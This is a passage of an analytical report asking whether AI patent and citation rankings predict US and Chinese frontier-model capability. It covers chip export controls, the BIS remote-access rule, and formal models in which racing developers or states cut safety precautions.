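| OpenAI | Not among the leaders | 19 |
| Anthropic | Not among the leaders | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Not among the leaders | 4 |

SCCEI names 11 leading patent holders across the two countries. Only Google, Baidu and Tsinghua University are also on the list of model developers. The other eight, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, probably had at most one notable model each, since the lowest count on that list is one.

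Patent holdings match the counts of notable models from 2014 to 2025 somewhat better than those from 2025 alone, when newer companies had overtaken several of the older ones. Over the longer period, Google had 191 notable models, Microsoft 42, Tsinghua 26 and Baidu 13. But IBM doesn't appear on the list for either period.

Age explains some of the difference. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it had almost no time to obtain patents before the data end. Anthropic, founded in 2021, could have had only a few. OpenAI has existed since 2015, long enough to build a large portfolio if it had made patents a priority.

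Secrecy often protects a training method better than a patent does, because a patent requires disclosure and its owner can enforce it only after discovering that someone else is using the invention. Anyone can take apart a phone to look for a patented component, but it is much harder to detect a technique that a competitor uses inside its own data centre, where outsiders see only the finished model's answers. In 2025, developers offered 45 of 95 notable models only through this kind of interface, called an API, according to Stanford HAI.

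Companies that release their models openly have a different reason to hold few patents. A company that wants others to adopt its model gains little from a right to stop them using it. Patent examiners also count a published method as earlier work, so nobody can later patent it as new. The developer can still apply for a patent before publishing or, in some countries, within a short grace period afterward.

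Older technology companies often patent for defence. A company with thousands of products is easy to sue, and a large portfolio lets it threaten a countersuit or negotiate an exchange of licences. The number of patents it needs depends on how many competitors could sue it, which has little to do with how good its AI models are. IBM and Tencent have many more products to defend than Anthropic.

### Publishing and building

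Citation counts also miss the leading developers. Industry produced 60% of notable AI models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. In 2025 it produced 87 of 95, or 91.6%, and universities working alone produced one. But industry's entries among the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024.

The fall in papers is a little less steep than it looks. Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, more than the six credited to all of industry. The count of six must therefore exclude papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. Companies still take part in influential research, but they publish less of it on their own.

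Universities wrote 68% of all AI papers in 2024 and companies wrote 11%. A country's citation share therefore mainly measures the work of its universities rather than its companies, which account for most of its model count. Citation share and model count can move in opposite directions if those companies stop publishing their best work.

### From filing to frontier

Patents usually take two to four years to be granted, so most of those granted in 2024 were filed between 2020 and 2022. Frontier models change much faster. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering. By mid-April 2025, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had each set a new record in Epoch AI's capability scores.

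If OpenAI had filed a patent application on the day it released o1-mini, the patent office would normally have published it in March 2026. A grant would follow between September 2026 and September 2028. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best capability score would rise by 28 to 56 points between filing and grant. For comparison, Google's best model led Alibaba's by 8.7 points at the end of 2025.

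Patents are a slow indicator, but they could still predict a country's model output several years later if they measure something that changes slowly, such as the size of its engineering workforce. The prediction depends on the delay assumed, and anyone who chooses the delay after seeing the results can make patents fit almost any outcome. In 2015, the US share of AI patents peaked at 42.8%, while China's was under 20%. A ten-year delay would fit the US lead in notable models in 2025 quite well, but would also imply a huge Chinese lead in 2034. A one-year delay would have put China far ahead already.

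### The gap in late 2026

US models were still ahead of Chinese ones in late 2026, probably by several months. The two best measurements date from the first half of the year. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, which is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries because the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese.

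Epoch also put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points. At 14 points a year, that gap would equal about seven months instead of four. The frontier may therefore have been advancing faster in 2026, at about 24 points a year.

Several sources express the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10–15% over the previous 12 months, 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. But Stanford had reported 2.7% in March, so these sources must be using different scales.

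Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the ratings behind it as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. On the standard scale for such ratings, a difference of d points predicts how often users will prefer the higher-rated model:

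chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Given a 39-point difference in ratings, users would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would raise the gap from 2.7% to 8.4% without changing any of the predictions.

The gap between US and Chinese models is also hard to measure in months because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. For example, the best US model might score 140 in January, a new one 150 in July, and a Chinese model 146 in October. China is three months behind if the comparison is with the US model scoring just above, nine months behind if it is with the one just below, and about five and a half months behind if it uses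 a line drawn between the two US scores. The blogger prefers fitted lines, which make the result less dependent on the date of a single release.

A strong release can also change the apparent gap for a few weeks. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June, with Fable 5. The gap could also widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing pressure from chip export controls among other causes.

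### Prediction or common cause

Patents and papers gave early signs of China's progress. In Fang and colleagues' data, China overtook the United States in annual AI patents around 2020. Papers were a less clear sign, because China was already close to the United States in the most-cited 10% but in 2021 had only 33 of the 100 most-cited papers, against 64 for the United States. No Chinese model came within 0.4% of the best US model on Arena until February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 briefly did. According to the German broadcaster DW, China has gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind.

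Someone who relied on patents in 2020 would have been right to pick China as the main challenger. Patent shares also correctly indicated the direction of change, since China's share rose and its models narrowed the gap with American ones. But patent shares overstated China's position, because its share of AI patents passed 70% while the United States still had the best models. The patent data also did not show how large the remaining gap was.

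Patents came first, but that doesn't mean they led to better models. China's large supply of engineers, its big technology companies and its government's support for AI could have increased patents, papers and models separately. Patents may have appeared first simply because a routine improvement is easier to produce than a frontier model. Paying for more patents should eventually improve a country's models if patents contribute to capability, but if both have a common cause, it would raise the indicator without improving capability.

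The list of developers suggests that patents and frontier models have a common cause. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and MiniMax had 26 notable models between them in 2025, and SCCEI names none of them among the leading patent holders. Baidu and Tsinghua, which are leading patent holders, had five. But the two groups are linked. Z.ai, for example, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua, so research that produced patents and papers may also have trained people who later built models. In that case, patents would reflect that training even though they did not lead to the models themselves.

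Language-processing patents might be a better predictor, since language processing is the subfield closest to today's frontier models. US patenting in this subfield grew earlier and more steadily than China's, which accelerated sharply after 2020. SCCEI suggests that China was rapidly learning from large language models. But many patents granted between 2021 and 2023 came from applications filed before 2021, so this explanation is doubtful for much of the increase. If Chinese companies were already filing more language patents by then, the rise looks more like an early sign of capability than a reaction to ChatGPT. One country's history is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

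### Compute, chips, talent and money

Other indicators, such as training compute, might predict better than patents. Compute ranks the top two countries correctly, and its concentration in the United States and China fits the lack of frontier models from other countries. But part of this agreement is built in, because Epoch can list a model as notable for its training cost alone. Compute is also a poor basis for long-range forecasts, since analysts can estimate it only once a developer has trained the model or at least started building the data centre.

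Chips can be counted earlier, but the available figures are by chip designer, not by country. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. These shares are consistent with a US lead. Where chips are made is a poor predictor of where models are built. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, but Taiwan isn't on Stanford's chart of notable models for 2025.

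Counting data centres gives a strange ranking. The United States has 5,427, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. South Korea isn't among the top 15, so it probably has fewer than 144. Stanford warns that the count ignores size, computing capacity and how heavily operators use each site. Electricity consumption partly reflects size, and it puts the United States first, China second and Europe third, but it also includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

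The number of AI specialists is a surprisingly poor predictor of notable models outside the two leading countries. Across the seven countries in the test with data, not counting the United States, the rank correlation between the number of AI authors and inventors and the number of notable models is about −0.2. Germany has 48,520 authors and inventors but no notable models, while South Korea has 5,960 of them and five notable models. The South Korean figure probably misses many company engineers, but a large research community evidently isn't enough to produce notable models without a company willing to pay for training.

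Private investment figures put the leading countries in the right order but greatly exaggerate the gap between them. In 2025, private investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Lynch. These figures exclude Chinese government funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to CIW. Even if all of that was invested in the last ten years of the period, adding the yearly average to China's private investment would only reduce the ratio to about 9 to 1. The United States is several months ahead while spending about nine times as much on this estimate, so either each additional dollar produces less progress at the frontier or much of the money goes to things other than training.

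Comparing organisations would test all these predictors better than comparing countries, because there are hundreds of organisations and only a few countries build frontier models. A good study would record each organisation's patents, highly cited papers, computing capacity, staff and funding in one year, such as 2020. It would then test which of these best predicted benchmark scores five years later, with that interval fixed in advance. It would include the many organisations that never built a notable model, because a list of successful developers can't show how often organisations with large patent portfolios fail to build one. For patents, the important result would be whether they still improve the prediction once the study accounts for computing capacity and funding.

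## Patent and citation figures in export-control decisions

In December 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the US chip designer Nvidia, cited China's share of AI patents to argue that US companies should compete in the Chinese market. He told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that China had 70% of the previous year's AI patents, according to CSIS's transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). In the same talk, he said US models were about six months ahead of Chinese ones and US chips were generations ahead.

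### Huang's case for competing in China

Huang divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He said that China has twice as much energy as the United States, builds data centres much faster and is well ahead in open-source models. The US lead was in chips and in the very best models. His argument for selling to China then runs roughly as follows:

1. China has the people to build a complete set of AI technology of its own.
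2. Nvidia can't sell its chips there, so Chinese developers have to use domestic ones.
3. Their business helps Huawei and other Chinese chip companies to improve.
4. China will export the complete package, and countries that build on it will find it hard to switch.
5. Meanwhile, US companies lose revenue that would have paid for research.

Huang used the patent figure only to support his claim about people, along with the quality of China's universities and the statement that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, which describes their nationality rather than where they work. The patents add little evidence that China could replace Nvidia, because most AI patents have nothing to do with making chips, and Huang himself placed these researchers in the model and application layers. Huawei's record as a chip designer is more direct evidence.

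The 70% figure also can't show how China responded to U.S. controls on advanced AI chips. It matches China's share of AI patents granted in 2023, the latest figure in the AI Index at the time. Applicants filed most of those patents between 2019 and 2021, before the controls began in October 2022.

On chips, Huang relied on growth rates, saying that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20–30%. If the rest of the world grew by 25%, a Chinese industry one-tenth of its size would catch up in about five years. It would catch up only in size, though, because a small industry can double its sales with older kinds of chips and still be unable to make good chips for training AI.

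The evidence for the lost revenue is better. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), written for the US think tank ITIF, estimates that a complete break with China would cost US companies about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion, less than companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. The model covers all chips, not just AI chips, but it suggests that Huang's Chinese rivals would not be the main winners at first. Lost sales may also harm research less than Huang fears. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no impact of the recent controls on innovation.

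Nvidia would profit directly from the policy Huang recommended, which is a good reason to check his claims but doesn't make them wrong. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved partly in his direction. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions concerned shipment volumes, manufacturing capacity and checks on customers, none of which depends on a patent count.

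### The same figures in a case for tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls can cite the same 70% figure. They can argue that if China has so many skilled AI developers, it could make good use of any advanced chips it gets, so denying it chips would slow it down more. China's large share of highly cited papers in the ASPI tracker can support the same argument.

The two sides agree that China has the talent. They disagree about how soon Chinese companies could replace foreign chips, and the patent share says very little about that. Suppose an analyst thinks a 70% share would be 90% likely if good substitutes were about to arrive, and 80% likely if they were ten years away. If the analyst started out undecided, the figure should raise the probability of early substitutes from 50% to only 53%:

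0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

Those likelihoods are invented, but they should be close together. China's patent share reflects its many software patents, its subsidies and how analysts credit patents to offices, all of which could be the same whether or not its chips were good.

Prominent supporters of controls have relied on the US lead in hardware rather than on patent or citation figures. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed new restrictions in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to keep advanced chips from an enemy and protect the US lead in AI. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in 2024 that Chinese technology was years behind and that the controls were working. A patent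 ranking with China far ahead fits badly with Raimondo's defence of the controls but better with a warning about China's potential, so the choice of indicator can depend on which argument a speaker wants to make.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper on the restrictions, also uses patent and citation figures to show how much China gained from foreign trade, investment and collaboration. It reports that Chinese applicants' share of patents filed at the USPTO rose from 0.2% in 2000 to 7.2% in 2022. Their share of the most-cited 1% of patents filed in the United States, in Europe or through the international system rose from 0.2% in 1998 to about 8% in 2020. Evidence of these gains could support either restricting such exchanges or preserving them.

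### What a control on chips needs to know

To predict what a chip control will do, officials need to know how far Chinese developers depend on foreign hardware, how much computing power they can get and how losing some of it would affect their models. The compute available for training a model is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

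If a Chinese chip runs at one-third the speed of an American one, a developer can make up for it by using three times as many chips, provided that factories can make them and the software can keep them all busy. This would normally use more electricity, but Huang's point about China's energy supply suggests that the country could provide the extra power. Patent counts don't measure chip speed, manufacturing capacity, how well software uses the chips, or electricity supply.

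| What officials need to know | Direct evidence | What patents and citations add |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign hardware | Chips in use by maker, and the output and performance of Chinese chips | Which companies are working on substitutes |
| Compute available | Sales, smuggling and capacity rented abroad | Almost nothing |
| Effect of denial on models | Delayed or smaller training runs, and changes in the gap between models | Very little, and several years late |

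Stanford SCCEI interprets China's heavy citation of US AI patents as dependence on US technology, and suggests that export controls may interrupt some of the flow of knowledge. A ban on chips could reduce learning that requires access to the hardware or contact with US engineers, but it doesn't cut off the knowledge in published patents, which anyone can read.

Citations could mislead officials. Fang and colleagues found that the imbalance between Chinese and US citations was greatest in algorithms and smaller in hardware. If officials took citations as a measure of dependence, they would conclude that China relies on the United States more for algorithms than for chips. Huang's assessment was the reverse, with a US lead of six months in models and several generations in chips.

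### Patenting after earlier controls

Economists have used patents in a different way, to test whether controls slow or encourage Chinese innovation. Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after reviewing their military use, the size of US exports and whether China could buy them elsewhere. The researchers compared companies that had imported the 59 controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones:

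effect = change among affected companies − change among comparison companies

If affected companies went from 10 patent applications a year to 18, and comparison companies went from 10 to 14, the estimated effect would be 4 applications a year, or 40% of the starting level. Subtracting the comparison companies' increase removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national rise in patenting.

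After the rule, affected companies' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% overall. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3%, and their applications in technologies related to the controlled goods by 65.1%. The increase in applications is uncertain, however. A method that matches the two groups' earlier trends more closely gave a similar increase in total patents, but its sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

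Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by 361%, but from a low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year, from a starting level of only about 0.02, so 100 suppliers went from roughly two related applications a year to nine. The estimate could also be too high, because Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from invoices dated 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that developed good substitutes were more likely to be suppliers by then, and those that tried and failed may be missing.

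Cao's team found the opposite effect for a different kind of restriction, the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology. The team matched sanctioned companies with unsanctioned ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. In the main analysis, which covers companies added to the list from 2013 to 2019, sanctions reduced patent applications by 9.9%.

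The fall was 14.0% when the researchers weighted patents by quality, measured by citations over three years relative to the average for similar patents. Part of the larger fall could come from weaker contacts abroad rather than worse inventions, since researchers who lose touch with a company may stop citing it.

Cao and colleagues traced the whole decline to companies that had worked with US inventors. Companies with the largest patent portfolios in their industries lost less. These findings suggest that the sanctions caused harm by ending collaboration, which a control on chips alone might leave intact.

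Other researchers have found that the Entity List increased innovation.

| Study | Restriction | Companies studied | Effect on patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods with military uses | Importers | +41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods with military uses | Domestic suppliers | +361% in related technologies |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Sanctioned companies added in 2013–19 | −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
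| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | Publicly traded companies, 2017–22 | Increase |

In *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) found the increase mainly among companies facing strong competition and high costs. Their sample of publicly traded companies may explain part of the disagreement, because such companies can raise money for research more easily than others.

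The two teams also counted different types of patents. Liu's team included utility models, whereas Cao's counted only invention patents. This difference can't explain the whole disagreement, because Liu's team also found an increase in granted invention patents.

The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao's team found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields, but fell in fields that use technology from the sanctioned fields. An export control could therefore encourage Chinese companies to develop replacement parts while harming the companies that need those parts. A national patent total would combine the two effects and might barely change.

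Government subsidies also make the results harder to interpret. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that sanctioned companies' research intensity rose 16.58% in the following year, and attributes part of the increase to subsidies. If Beijing responds to sanctions by paying companies to replace foreign technology, some of the extra patents may reflect those payments more than technical progress.

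None of these estimates isolates the effect of the AI chip controls that began in October 2022. Liu's data end in 2013, Cao's main results concern earlier sanctions, and Zhang's data end in 2022. Making an advanced AI chip is also much harder than replacing many of the goods covered by the 2007 rule, so a similar rise in patenting would not imply similar success.

### Whether more filings mean working substitutes

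A company can apply for a patent on a chip design long before it has a chip to sell. Examiners don't check whether a factory could make the chip at a reasonable price. A Chinese company could patent many improvements to an AI chip and still lack the manufacturing equipment, fast memory or software to train a large model on it.

Patents and business results can move in different directions. After the 2007 rule, affected companies filed more patents, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% compared with the other importers. The extra research evidently didn't make up for all their losses. Liu's team leaves open whether that research led to lasting technological improvement, which could take longer to appear than the period their data cover.

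A fall in patenting is just as hard to interpret. A sanctioned company may file fewer patents because it has less to patent, because it has become more secretive, or because it has stopped filing in countries where it can no longer sell. Sanctions could therefore reduce patent counts without slowing research.

Huang similarly inferred from growth that controls had failed. He said the absence of US companies had not set back China's AI industry, and cited the rapid growth of the country's semiconductor industry. But China's semiconductor industry could have grown quickly even if its AI models were worse than they would have been with Nvidia's chips. Testing that would require a comparison group, as in the patent studies, and none exists for China as a whole.

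Better evidence of substitution would be leading Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips, at a similar cost and without long delays. Analysts could also track how many usable chips Chinese factories produce and how many developers choose them when they can get foreign ones. Patents can help analysts find companies worth watching, especially if the analysts read the documents instead of counting them.

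### The rule on remote access

The latest US decision concerns chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a foreign data centre.

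Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence. Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

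The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance across a data centre or a group of linked ones, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For an AI chip, the measure is approximately:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of peak speed, these chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's threshold for a "large-scale" model, but only about a tenth of its estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A Chinese developer could still, without a licence, rent enough computing power to train a useful model, but not one at today's frontier.

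In the summary and opening background of its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS argues that the computing power of advanced chips could be used to train and run models for military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyberattacks. It also cites the risk that buyers will divert chips through other countries. For this reason, the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. These passages don't mention patents or citations.

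In its announcement, BIS (2026) calls the United States the global leader in advanced computing and AI, and presents the rule as closing a loophole in existing controls. That purpose would be the same if China had 30% of AI patents instead of over 70%. National patent totals also can't show who is renting chips in Malaysia or what they are training.

Politics may have affected the timing. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who was no longer Nvidia's chief executive when BIS released it.

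Patents could still help officials apply the rule. If a data centre operator requests a licence to serve a Chinese customer, that customer's patents might reveal work on missile guidance or military communications. Finding no such patents would prove little, because a company doing secret military work has good reason not to publish it.

Patent figures will be much less useful for judging whether the rule works, because applications first filed after it took effect will normally stay unpublished until at least May 2028. Changes in rented capacity, chip prices and the release dates of Chinese models could show an effect much sooner.

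## Misjudged capability, governance and racing between states

A country that overestimates a rival's AI capability may take unnecessary risks to stay ahead. Formal models of technology races make this plausible, and the United States has badly misjudged rivals' weapons programmes before. There is much less evidence that patent or citation rankings have caused a government to make this mistake, although people do use them in arguments about competition with China.

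### A race to build powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

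Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as winning is worth no more than losing, so the leader can be this careful and still win:

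leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.25. A close race is therefore dangerous even if the leader wants to be careful.

The model's most surprising result is that better information can make a disaster more likely. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if µ = 2 and e = 1 | Chance of disaster if µ = 1 and e = 0.5 |
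|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning, so it has a lot to lose by cutting safety. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. If teams know both capabilities, even a strong leader cuts safety when its rival is close behind. Knowing both capabilities is still safer than knowing only one's own in the right-hand column, where enmity is lower and capability matters less.

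### Luck and secrecy

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by d, then:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.25 gives a 56% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 92% chance if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety.

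When states learn about a rival's capability, they compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead is likely to decide the outcome.

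In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version seems closer to AI, since a developer in second place can also release a dangerous system.

Neither paper makes a general case for secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

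### A leader with the wrong figure

In both main models, whatever a country knows about its rival is true. In the following example, the leader instead has a false belief about its rival, so the example extends the models and is not a finding of either paper.

Suppose country A has a capability of 2.0, country B has 1.4, and enmity is 0.8. A's true lead is 0.6, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. For a perfectly decisive race, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker state's choice as (1 − e) × Δ ÷ e, which is 0.15 for B. Both countries then score 1.25, and in the model the stronger country wins a tie. The chance of a disaster is 25%.

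Now suppose A's analysts treat B's large number of patents as a sign of capability and rate B at 1.8. A thinks its lead is only 0.2, so it cuts its safety to 0.25. It still wins, with a score of 1.75, but the chance of a disaster is 75%. A would have won without taking the extra risk.

A could even conclude from a patent ranking that it is behind B. If the analysts estimate B's capability at 2.2, A uses the weaker state's formula with a gap of 0.2 and chooses a safety level of just 0.05.

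Underestimating B is also dangerous. If the analysts put B's capability at 1.2, A believes it leads by 0.8 and would win even with complete safety. A then chooses complete safety, its score falls to 1.0, and B wins with 1.25.

| A's estimate of B (true value 1.4) | A's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | B | 85% |
| 1.4 | 0.75 | A | 25% |
| 1.8 | 0.25 | A | 75% |
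| 2.2 | 0.05 | A | 95% |

The 85% figure applies only if B doesn't notice how careful A has become. If B did notice, it could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of a disaster would be about 60%.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting patents into capability. The example also exaggerates the effect of small errors, because the higher score always wins. If m were 5 and both countries made the same choices, B's lead of 0.25 after A's underestimate would give it a 78% chance of winning rather than a certain win. Emery-Xu's team cite an earlier model by Stafford and others that gives some support to the direction of the first error. In that model, overestimating a rival can lead a state to invest too much in capability and so raise the risk.

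If the example is roughly right, responding to inflated figures by playing down China's capability would be risky, because a government that underestimates its rival could lose its lead to a less careful government.

### How people act when they fall behind

An experiment gives limited support to the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices gave a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

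The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

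The players could see their true positions, so the experiment didn't test false beliefs. They also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The finding about opponents may matter more for governments than the one about position, because it suggests that one side's risk-taking, or perhaps even a false report of it, could lead the other to take more risks.

### The missile gap

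In the late 1950s, the United States greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

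The missile gap shows that an inflated estimate can speed up an arms race, but the error doesn't explain the whole build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it added over 95% of them after learning that the estimate was wrong. The false estimate may have created plans and political commitments that were hard to reverse, or the government may have had other reasons to keep building.

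Correcting the estimate of a rival did not stop the race for the atomic bomb either. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build the bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become likely, according to a history by Daniel Ellsberg that Emery-Xu's team cite.

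The United States has also made the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviet satellite programme. President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the US programme. He reversed course after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later.

None of these errors came from a public ranking. The belief in a missile gap came partly from the government's own intelligence estimates, which weakens the argument that leaders with access to secret information will recognize misleading figures.

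US officials can test a released Chinese model themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they could not do with a Soviet missile. But they can't test a model that its developer keeps secret, and the number of systems is a poor guide to what they can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger, and each could enter a conflict expecting to win. This danger would exist even if neither side cut back on safety to develop AI faster.

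### Rankings and the language of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of the race narrative as well as of an actual race, including less attention to safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. In the first model, race rhetoric could reduce safety by increasing enmity. With A's true lead of 0.6, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 would cut A's safety from 0.75 to 0.6, even if A's estimate of B were accurate.

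US companies and politicians often use the AI race with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules. The article argues that such language also reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign against a California bill on safety testing, in which opponents warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

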